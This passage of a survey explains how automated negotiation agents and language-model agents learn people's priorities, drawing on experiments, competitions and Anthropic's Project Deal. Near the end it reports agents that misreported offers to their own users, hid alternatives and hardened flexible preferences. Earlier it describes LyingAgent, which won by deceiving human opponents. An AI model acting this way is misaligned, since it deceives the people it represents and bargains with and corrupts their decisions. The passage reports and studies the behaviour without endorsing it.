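| Statements | 1 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Offer | 8/2 = 4 | 7/3 = 2.3 | 5/5 = 1 | 3/7 = 0.4 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0 | −0.8 |

The statements alone put bonus first, but the offer corrects this, and the average gives the true order.

The formula fails when an employee demands level 10, because the employer then gets nothing and the agent would have to divide by zero. The tally also grows as a person talks, while the ratio does not, so a talkative person's statements can outweigh their offers unless the agent first puts the tally and the ratio on a common scale.

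A deeper difficulty is the assumption that people demand the most on the issues they value most. An employee who opens with high demands on everything reveals nothing about their priorities, and one who thinks the employer cares little about bonuses may ask for a large bonus only because it seems easy to get. Tunalı, Aydoğan and Sanchez-Anguix report in *Rethinking Frequency Opponent Modeling in Automated Negotiation* that frequency models outperform more complex Bayesian models in negotiations between programs, but frequency models rest on assumptions that often fail in realistic settings.

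### Better predictions without better deals

Johnson and Gratch tested whether reading offers helps an agent that is bargaining with a person. They recruited 280 people online to play the employee in the job negotiation, with a limit of seven minutes, and analyzed the 232 who passed the attention checks. The experiment had a 2×2 design, in which two features of the agent varied independently:

- **What the agent learned from.** It used either the person's statements alone or both statements and offers.
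- **What its own offers revealed.** The agent looked for efficient offers that would give it 60 percent of the total value. Among these, it chose either the one with the most even levels, which says little about its priorities, or the one that conceded least on what it valued most.

#### Measuring accuracy

Johnson and Gratch scored the agent's final guess about the employee's priorities with Kendall's rank correlation coefficient, or tau. Tau is the number of pairs of issues that the guess puts in the right order minus the number it puts in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A perfect guess scores 1 and an exactly reversed one scores −1. Four issues make six pairs, so a guess with four pairs right and two wrong scores 2/6, or 0.33.

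The agent that also used offers was more accurate (F = 11.224, p = .001). Nazari and colleagues had found the same in records of finished negotiations, and this experiment confirmed it in live bargaining. But the improvement was modest. Judging from these figures, the choice of method explained only about 5 percent of the variation in accuracy.

People were also asked to rank the agent's priorities after the negotiation, and 190 of them did so. Johnson and Gratch report that people did worse at this when the agent's offers revealed more (p = .002). But the F value printed beside this result is 1.458, which would give a p of about .23, too high to be significant. One of the two numbers must be wrong, so this finding is uncertain.

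#### What happened to the deals

The agent's better predictions had no overall effect on joint value (F = 0.032, p = .859). More revealing offers did raise it:

| Average points | Offers that revealed little | Offers that revealed more |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides together | 102.3 | 106.2 |
| Employee | 36.3 | 40.8 |
| Employer's agent (by subtraction) | 66.0 | 65.4 |

Offers can help even if the person draws no conclusions from them. Suppose the employer's agent is choosing between two offers, each worth 52 points to itself. The first sets salary at level 5, bonus at 6, stock at 6 and vacation at 5, and is worth 60 points to the employee. The second sets them at levels 4, 9, 7 and 5, and is worth 66. By conceding most on bonus, which it values least, the agent gives the employee 6 more points without losing any points itself. This is an example of Pruitt's trial-and-error heuristic.

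The two features also interacted. When the agent's own offers revealed little, learning from the person's offers did raise joint value (p = .044). When they revealed more, learning seemed to lower it, though that difference could be due to chance (p = .075). A better model may therefore help most when an agent doesn't already make good trades by default.

All of these deals fell far short of the possible 128 points. Under the published scoring rule, a deal that sets bonus and vacation at the same level is worth 110, and each level by which bonus exceeds vacation adds 2. Averages of 102 and 106 therefore imply that vacation usually ended up above bonus, the reverse of what would benefit both sides. Unless the experiment used a slightly different scoring rule, the typical pair would have scored higher by setting every issue to level 5.

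#### Why a correct model may not help

Accuracy counts every pair of issues equally, but only some pairs matter for a trade. Here are four guesses the employer's agent could make about the employee, whose true order is salary, bonus, stock, vacation:

| Guess | Tau | Shows that bonus outranks vacation? |
|---|---|---|
| Salary, vacation, stock, bonus | 0 | No |
| Salary, stock, vacation, bonus | 0.33 | No |
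| Bonus, salary, vacation, stock | 0.33 | Yes |
| Salary, bonus, stock, vacation | 1 | Yes |

The first guess is the employer's own ranking, which Johnson and Gratch's agent uses when it has no evidence. Moving from the first guess to the second makes an agent more accurate, but it still misses the main trade. An agent that moves from the third guess to the fourth had already identified that trade. If the agent can ask only one question, it should ask about bonus and vacation.

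Another problem is that Johnson and Gratch scored the agent's final model, but the agent made its earlier offers using earlier and probably worse models. In a seven-minute negotiation, the agent may work out the person's priorities only after the two sides have settled most of the terms.

The person also has to accept the better offer. When the agent learned only from statements, people were less satisfied with their deal if its offers revealed more (4.98 versus 5.65 on a seven-point scale), even though this combination produced the most joint value. They also found the more revealing offers less realistic. Johnson and Gratch suggest that agents explain such offers, for instance by saying that the person seems willing to give up vacation and asking whether that is right.

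Johnson, Roediger and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Common Errors Students Make When Negotiating*, found that how well people did was closely tied to how well they understood their opponent's preferences. But skilled negotiators may be good both at understanding others and at making offers, so this link doesn't show that an agent would gain by improving only its model of the opponent. Some participants failed to ask for useful information, and others obtained it but didn't use it.

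### When people lie about their priorities

Gratch and colleagues theorize that the best lie is to claim to share the other side's priorities. In *Predictive Models of Malicious Behavior in Human Negotiations*, Nazari and Gratch used a large collection of face-to-face negotiations to test whether this theory applies outside its restrictive assumptions.

It is unclear how often people lie to an agent. IAGO can record every false statement about preferences because the experimenters assign the preferences. Mell and Gratch logged these lies but don't report how many there were. Mell and colleagues call lying uncommon in their account of the first human-agent competition, but give no figure. Johnson and Gratch don't give one either, so we can't tell from these experiments how much accuracy an agent loses to lies.

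If the employee in the job example falsely claims to rank the issues as the employer does, an agent that believes the lie has a tau of 0, no better than if it had heard nothing. Offers provide some protection, since the employee has to ask for bonus at some point to profit from the lie. But averaging offers and statements can hide the conflict between them. Suppose the employee makes the same offer as before and only one statement, the false claim that vacation matters more than bonus. The lie narrowly outweighs the offer in Nazari's model, which scores vacation at 0.71 and bonus at 0.67.

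An agent could instead compare the two rankings before combining them and ask again if they differ greatly. A large difference doesn't prove that the employee lied, because an honest employee may also ask for what they think the employer will readily give.

The agent could also trust some answers more than others. Suppose half of all employees prefer bonus to vacation, and 30 percent of these falsely claim the opposite to match the employer. Employees who prefer vacation tell the truth. Of 100 employees, 65 will say vacation matters more, and 15 of those, or 23 percent, will be lying. The other 35 will truthfully say bonus matters more. If people lie as the theory predicts, the agent can safely believe an answer that reveals a difference in priorities, which is the kind that leads to a trade. It should be more careful when an employee claims to share its priorities.

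The agent's own behavior may affect how honest people are. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Mell, Lucas and colleagues, 2020), people chose which tactics an agent could use on their behalf, negotiated with another agent, and could then revise their choices. After facing a tough negotiator, they were much more willing to let their own agent lie and manipulate emotions. They were giving instructions for a later negotiation, so it is uncertain whether they would have lied to the tough agent itself.

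### Competitions against people

In 2017, ANAC added a league in which agents bargain with people. According to Mell and colleagues, about 25 people played against each of six agents, including a baseline called Pinocchio. The winner, LyingAgent, convinced people that it wanted the same items they did, conceded things it barely valued, and kept nearly 70 percent of the points. It averaged 9.64 points more than Pinocchio. The runner-up, Agent Cena, used aggressive messages and slow concessions, and averaged 6.86 points more than Pinocchio.

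People liked the other agents less when those agents took a larger share of the points, but there was no such pattern for LyingAgent, whose victims could not see that the split was unfair.

Most agents' scores were unrelated to how many truthful statements people made about their preferences. One agent, Elphaba, did worse when people made more. Mell and colleagues conclude that most of the agents made poor use of what people told them. LyingAgent was an exception. When it made many offers, it scored better if people had also made many statements, which makes sense because it had to know what they wanted to claim to want the same. These comparisons are weak evidence, since each rests on fewer than 30 people and the experimenters didn't control how much people said.

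In the 2018 league, each person negotiated with the same agent three times in a row. *The Likeability-Success Tradeoff* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2019) describes several entries that combined statements with offers, but the winner, Equalist, relied on favors. It gave the person a very good deal in the first negotiation and asked for one in return in the second. Its average score rose from 24.5 points in the first to 36.1 in the second. Over all three negotiations it averaged 89.7 points, and Pinocchio averaged 72.8. The favors moved points between negotiations without requiring either side to find better trades within them.

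The league returned in 2025 as a pilot at an AI conference in Montreal, where people and agents could exchange offers for up to five minutes but could not ask questions. ANAC's *HAN 2025 Pilot* (2025) lists 27 people and 1,452 negotiations in three scenarios, with agreement rates of 40, 47 and 49 percent. These rates probably don't reflect ordinary bargaining. The organizers ranked the people, not the agents, and counted only each person's best few scores in each scenario, so players had good reason to hold out for an excellent deal and try again if they failed. Five people played more than half of the negotiations.

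Agents in the first full edition, in 2026, could send free text along with their offers, so an agent could now ask a person about their priorities in its own words. Under the rules in ANAC's *Call for Submissions* (2026), language models imitating people could serve as opponents in a qualifying round, and agents would then face people recruited online. The organizers ranked agents on the utility they obtained and on how people perceived them, and ANAC's *Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) reports that they announced winners in both categories in August. But the agents also differed in how they made offers and tried to persuade people, so we can't tell from the rankings how much the questions contributed.

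## Language models that interview people and bargain for them

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can interview people in ordinary language. They can ask open-ended questions and don't need a menu of statements like IAGO's. If an employee says "I'd take less money if I could work from home on Fridays", a language model can add working from home to the list of issues. The methods described so far would miss it because their list is fixed from the start.

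*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) describes generative active task elicitation, in which a model interviews a user with open-ended questions and then makes decisions based on the answers. The usual alternative is written instructions, which require users to think of everything that matters by themselves.

However, a language model doesn't automatically keep a record of which preferences are still possible. Its memory of the interview is the transcript. When the employee says that bonus matters more than vacation, that answer is added to the transcript, but there is no list of possible priority orders from which to remove the ones it rules out. The model may still draw the right conclusion when it makes an offer, but the user can't check which priorities it has ruled out, whether it has detected a contradiction, or whether another question would change the negotiating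 plan.

Developers can rely on the model to keep track of what people say within the conversation, perhaps after extra training, or have it translate their statements into constraints or probabilities for a separate program.

### Keeping track within the conversation

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models learn a user's preferences over several rounds. In each round, the model recommended one of three flights, which differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It then found out which flight the simulated user preferred. There were only 624 possible users, so a conventional program could calculate the exact probability of each using Bayes' rule. The table shows how often each assistant picked the right flight from new sets of three.

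| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the user's choices | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian program's guesses | 57% | 76% |

Guessing at random would be right 33 percent of the time, so the smallest models learned almost nothing. Asking models to reason step by step didn't help much, and neither did extending the test to 30 rounds. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that untrained models often use simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

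Training improved the models greatly, and imitating the Bayesian program, including its wrong guesses, worked better than imitating an assistant that always knew the right flight. A plausible reason is that the evidence early in the conversation was not enough to infer the right flight, while the Bayesian program's guesses reflected what the evidence supported at each point. The trained models also did better than untrained models at recommending hotels and online shop products, neither of which they had seen in training.

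Qiu and colleagues then tested the models on choices made by 500 people. Every assistant was less accurate than with simulated users, because people's choices didn't always match the preferences they had stated. The untrained models started well, since most people like cheap flights, but they didn't improve. The models trained on Bayesian guesses did better than the Bayesian program. That program evaluates each hypothesis by whether it fits the user's choice, so inconsistent choices can cause errors, as they do in the elimination method.

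In one experiment, the researchers asked the models to rate the user's preferences on a scale from 1 to 5, and had a conventional program calculate the best flight from those ratings. This generally worked better than asking the models to recommend a flight, so the models had learned more about the user than they used in their recommendations.

These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may keep track better. But *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) also found departures from Bayes' rule when models judged evidence in simulated trials. Large models' stated beliefs correlated moderately with the correct probabilities, and the errors persisted even when the models were told to follow Bayes' rule.

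#### Is there a record inside the model?

A model might behave like a Bayesian without representing the user's preferences internally. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) used probes to look for such a representation in the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained. Probes are simple statistical tools for estimating a quantity from a network's internal activity.

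The probes detected estimates of the user's preferences in the middle layers of both trained versions of Gemma 2 9B. The version trained on Bayesian guesses had estimates closer to the correct probabilities, and its recommendations matched the Bayesian program's more often (84 percent of the time, against 69 percent for the other version). The other version's recommendations improved when Tsvilodub and colleagues transferred the Bayesian-trained version's internal estimates into it.

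Training can therefore create a kind of record. But changing the estimates only partly affected what the model recommended, and no single layer contained all the relevant information. Only researchers with access to the network can read such a record, so users can't use it to check what the agent has understood.

### Training a model to ask

The models in the flight task learned only from choices, but an interviewer also has to decide what to ask. *Ask to Be Sure* (2026) warns that a chatbot can seem interactive while learning little about what the user wants. Its training method rewards models for asking questions that reduce uncertainty.

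Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate a Bayesian program that asks questions and updates its estimates from the answers. In one task, a simulated user has hidden weights for eight features of films. The model can ask the user to compare ten pairs of films, and must then recommend one of 40 others. The Bayesian program, or teacher, keeps uncertain estimates of the weights, much like the method of Bourdache and colleagues. At each turn it asks for the comparison with the highest expected information gain, usually one whose answer is hard to predict.

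Li and colleagues trained one version of the model to copy only the questions and recommendations. A second version also wrote down the estimated weights at every turn, and the estimated utility of every film before recommending one. The first version gathered a lot of information but often failed to turn it into a good recommendation. The second recommended films that ranked, on average, about a tenth of the way down the user's own list, or fourth or fifth out of 40. The untrained model's recommendations ranked near the middle, as random ones would. The best language model previously reported on this task recommended films about a sixth of the way down.

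The teacher sometimes repeats a question because it assumes that answers can be wrong. In this test, repeating a question wasted a turn, since the simulated user always answers the same question the same way. With a real person, a repeated question could reveal a mistake.

The model's new skill was narrow. Li and colleagues also trained it to work out hidden electronic circuits and to guess secret words, but training on two of the three tasks hardly helped with the third. The models trained by Qiu and colleagues did transfer what they had learned from flights to hotels, but those two tasks are much more alike. A model trained to ask about films may therefore be poor at interviewing someone about a job.

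Developers can also leave the choice of questions to a separate program. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) combines a language model with an explicit Bayesian calculation. Li and colleagues object that such methods require more computation at every turn. In *VISTA* (2026), a separate statistical model estimates a user's values from survey answers. It picks the question that should reveal the most about the answers it has to predict, even if another question would reveal more about the user in general. It stops when the best remaining question is expected to reveal less than a set fraction of what the best first question was expected to reveal. Like minimax regret, this method avoids questions that don't matter for the task, but it doesn't weigh the benefit of the remaining questions against the burden on the user.

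### ASTRA: a language model with a solver

Kwon, Hae and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRA*, divided the work of negotiating between language models and a linear-programming solver. Their agent bargains with a counterpart over three kinds of camping supplies. It keeps an explicit record of how many points each item seems to be worth to the counterpart, using three modules:

- **Preference asker.** It questions the counterpart early in the negotiation. If the reply is unclear, the agent assumes that the counterpart's priorities are the reverse of its own, which is also where Mell and Gratch's optimistic agents start.
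- **Consistency checker.** It looks for statements that contradict the record, and for proposals that would give the counterpart fewer points than the agent's last offer.
- **Preference updater.** It revises the record as the counterpart says more.

The second test can expose a lie. Suppose an employee falsely claims to value vacation at 3 points per level and bonus at 1, and the employer's agent records those values. The agent offers level 5 on bonus and level 8 on vacation, but the employee asks for level 8 on bonus and level 5 on vacation. Under the recorded values, the employee has asked for a deal worth 6 points less than the offer, so the record must be wrong.

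The test assumes that the counterpart bargains sensibly. But Kwon and colleagues found that their counterpart, also a language model, sometimes proposed or accepted deals worth less to it than ones it had already been offered. Such errors could lead ASTRA's checker to infer the wrong priorities for the counterpart.

#### From priorities to offers

The solver looks for the division of supplies that maximizes

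A + (1 − λ)P

where A is the agent's points, P is the counterpart's estimated points, and λ is a number from 0 to 1. At 0, the solver counts both sides' points equally, and at 1, it counts only the agent's. A language model sets λ in response to the counterpart's behavior, at around 0.9 if the counterpart has become greedier and 0.3 if it has become more generous. It also sets a cap on the agent's own points, so that the agent can lower its demands over time.

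The solver runs many times with slightly different settings. The agent then chooses among the resulting offers by estimating how likely the counterpart is to accept each one and how well it fits a negotiating tactic. Kwon and colleagues vary the settings partly to protect against errors in the record. But all the offers are based on the same estimate of the counterpart's priorities, because the record contains one set of points rather than all the sets that are still possible.

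Kwon and colleagues ran 100 simulated negotiations against GPT-4o for each version of their agent.

| Agent | Agent's points per deal | Counterpart's points per deal | No deal | Agent's average, including no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the solver and offer selection | 24.3 | 14.5 | 16% | 21.2 |
| Without them | 20.8 | 16.8 | 4% | 20.1 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 18.9 | 19.1 | 0% | 18.9 |

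The full agent scored 3.6 points more per deal than the version without the solver, but only 1.1 points more per negotiation, because it walked away more often. It failed to reach a deal 85 percent of the time against a counterpart instructed to be greedy. The experiment doesn't show what the questions contributed, since Kwon and colleagues did not run the agent with its asker or checker switched off.

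The evidence also comes from models that are now old for this field. GPT-4o mini maintained the record and GPT-4o made the decisions. The other counterparts were Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A stronger model might make fewer of the mistakes that the solver prevents. Six experts judged the full agent's moves more strategic than its counterpart's, but no human negotiated with it.

### Turning remarks into probabilities

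In *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) keep many hypotheses about a party's preferences instead of one. Each hypothesis combines weights for the issues with values for the levels of each issue. A language model reduces what the party says to a target, such as an issue or a comparison of two issues, and a stance, such as "prefer" or "oppose". A conventional program then updates the probability of every hypothesis.

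The program assumes that people are more likely to express a preference for issues with larger weights. If a hypothesis gives bonus a weight of 3/11, the likelihood of a remark in favor of bonus is also 3/11. The likelihood of a remark comparing two issues depends on the ratio of their weights.

Suppose, as before, that an employee ranks salary first and stock above vacation, so bonus can be second, third or last. The agent again gives the issues 5, 3, 2 and 1 points by rank.

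| Remark | Bonus second | Bonus third | Bonus last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| "The bonus is important to me" | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| "The bonus matters more than vacation" | 57% | 34% | 9% |

The elimination method could not use the first remark, because the remark compares nothing. It would use the second to rule out the last order, whereas this program still gives that order a 9 percent chance. This caution protects the agent from slips and misunderstandings, but also slows its learning from clear statements.

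The formula can also give too much weight to repeated remarks, as can Johnson and Gratch's running tally. If the program counts each remark separately, an employee who says three times that the bonus is important raises the probability of the first order to 75 percent, although the second and third remarks add little new information.

The program combines remarks with offers. It assumes that each party starts with high demands and concedes over time. A hypothesis about a party's preferences therefore becomes more likely if, under that hypothesis, the party's offer is worth about as much to that party as the program predicts for that stage.

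#### Did the remarks help?

Konishi and colleagues tested the method in a simulated negotiation over a sports facility, with six parties and five issues. Only 3 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to everyone. The researchers ran 500 negotiations with each method, using GPT-4.1 for all the agents. The table compares versions in which all six parties used the same method. The error is the leading party's mean squared error in estimating the others' scores.

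| How agents estimated preferences | All six agreed | At least five agreed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit estimate | 37% | 76% | not measured |
| The language model estimated the scores | 32% | 69% | 163 |
| Bayesian program, offers only | 56% | 92% | 189 |
| Bayesian program, offers and remarks | 62% | 89% | 159 |

Most of the improvement came from the Bayesian program. Adding remarks raised full agreement from 56 to 62 percent, but with 500 negotiations in each condition, chance could just barely explain that difference. Remarks also slightly lowered the rate at which at least five parties agreed. When only the leading party used the program, remarks made almost no difference (46 percent against 45).

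The language model's own estimates were nearly as accurate as the full method's, but they led to half as many full agreements. Konishi and colleagues suggest that their method did better because its errors were more balanced across the parties, but by their own figures the language model's errors were almost as evenly spread. A program that updates by a fixed rule may also change its estimates more steadily from round to round, which would make the offers more consistent.

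The method also uses only what the parties say and doesn't choose questions. It assumes that their statements are broadly true, so a party could skew the results by lying about its priorities.

### Knowing the priorities without using them

Even a correct record is useful only if the agent acts on it. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. Two language-model agents negotiated the sale of a car, with ten terms such as price, color, warranty and delivery date. Some agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, which they could otherwise have learned by asking good questions. Utility runs from 0 for walking away to 1 for an agent's ideal deal.

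| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer benefited. The seller's loss was small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that the knowledge helped the seller.

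The agents' written reasoning showed that they identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. But when they conceded something the other side wanted, they usually didn't ask for anything in return. For example, sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who kept theirs. An employer's agent that behaved this way would learn that the employee cares about the bonus and offer a larger one without asking for less vacation.

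The final price depended much more on the first price either side named than on how much the two sides cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues also required agents to write down what they would give and what they would ask for before each offer. This did not bring deals closer to the efficient ones. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13 to 20 percent. This could be chance, since that share also varied between two sets of runs with the same uninformed setup, from 13 percent in one to 5 percent in the other.

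When both sides had the information, deals were closer to efficient than when neither did, but the gain went to the buyer. Johnson and Gratch's agent also made better predictions without reaching better deals overall, though it had to work out the employee's priorities. In this study the agents had the priorities from the start, so learning them late can't explain the result.

The main experiments used Qwen3-235B, and Cosentino and colleagues repeated them with DeepSeek-R1. Both models are from 2025, so stronger ones may bargain better. ASTRA's solver is a possible remedy because it does the step these agents left out, which is to look for the deal that gives the agent the most for any given concession.

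Lei (2026), in *PrefBench*, found a similar weakness when only the price was negotiable. Language models sold car options to simulated buyers who differed in how much they would pay. The models closed more than 99 percent of deals, but the best of them made an average profit of $6,749, barely more than random pricing ($6,572) and less than half as much as a simple rule that started with a high price and then lowered it ($14,774). A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence that an agent has understood the other side or bargained well.

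### Keeping the user involved

If the agent works for the person it interviews, it can also ask questions while searching for a deal. People may not know what they want until they see a proposal. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) studied this with a scheduling problem based on San Francisco's schools. An agent had to choose one of three start times for each of ten schools, which gives 59,049 possible schedules. Language models played principals, parents and officials. Each had a hidden utility function but spoke in ordinary language, such as asking for a school not to start too early.

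In nearly 3,500 conversations, the agent found the best possible schedule for the person 65 percent of the time. With only one exchange, it did so 17 percent of the time, even though the person tried to mention everything relevant at the start. Agents with a solver and other tools designed for the problem found better schedules in fewer exchanges than general chatbots did. This advantage shrank as the language models improved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, which suggests ASTRA's solver might also matter less with a newer model.

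#### How the user's presence changes the agent

*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* examined what happens when the user stays available while the agent bargains. It covers 11,200 negotiations in seven games, with eight models including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Some agents had the user's preferences in their instructions and no user to consult. The others had to learn the preferences by asking a simulated user, who was available before and during the negotiation and had to approve the deal.

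Agents with a user obtained 13.7 percent more on average. The gain fell to 7.0 percent when the user took part only in the first conversation, and disappeared when the user answered every question with a phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". The gain therefore came from the user's answers, about half of it from the interview before the talks.

But there was no significant gain in the two games where the parties divide several items that they value differently. One was the camping game that Kwon and colleagues used. The result is still encouraging for elicitation, because the agents that had to ask did about as well as those that started with the exact values. But a real user could not state those values as easily as a simulated one.

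The user's presence also led to misconduct. In 14.3 percent of negotiations, the agent misled its own user, usually by misreporting what had happened or leaving out an important alternative. The rate ranged from 1.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Misleading the user brought no measurable gain. Even when the user gave only passive replies, the agent misled them in 8.6 percent of negotiations.

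Misreported offers are a problem for any method that asks the user questions during the talks. In one example, the agent reports an offer of $52 when the real offer is $48. The user's decision to accept or reject is then about an offer that doesn't exist, and an agent that treats it as evidence about the user's preferences will learn the wrong thing.

Agents also exaggerated what their users had said. One user described a price as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the other side that the price was non-negotiable. Agents turned flexible preferences into fixed demands in 17 percent of negotiations with a user, compared with 3 percent without one. They may have done this as a tactic or lost track of the distinction, and the transcript alone may not show which. An explicit record that separated wishes from limits would at least let the user check that the agent had understood.

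### Project Deal: a trial with real belongings

Anthropic tested the whole process, from interview to exchange, in Project Deal, an experiment with 69 of its employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers became the instructions for that person's agent, which had a budget of $100. The agents traded the employees' real belongings without checking back with the people they represented, an approach Anthropic does not recommend for agents in general use.

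The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In a survey, participants rated the deals as fair on average and were broadly satisfied. Forty-six percent said they would pay for such a service.

One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic saw this as a sign of how well Claude had understood his taste. But the interview had missed that the value of one item depended on another, as with the overlapping items in a utility graph. A second snowboard is usually worth much less to someone who already has one. The agent could have caught this by asking him to approve the purchase.

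Anthropic ran the market four times with the same interviews. In two of the runs, it randomly gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus completed about two more deals per person than Haiku. It also sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. People hardly noticed the difference. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of these runs and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku, a split that could easily be chance.

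Both models worked from the same interview answers, so the better prices came from how they used the answers and bargained. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had asked for higher prices in the interview.

Project Deal shows that a short interview can be enough for agents to make trades that people accept. It can't show how good the interviews were, because Anthropic didn't test longer interviews, different questions or no interview at all. Any mistake in an interview also carried over to all four runs. Satisfaction is a poor measure of how accurately Claude had learned people's preferences, since participants didn't notice when a weaker agent got them worse prices. The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading with colleagues, so they may also have been easier to please than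 most customers.
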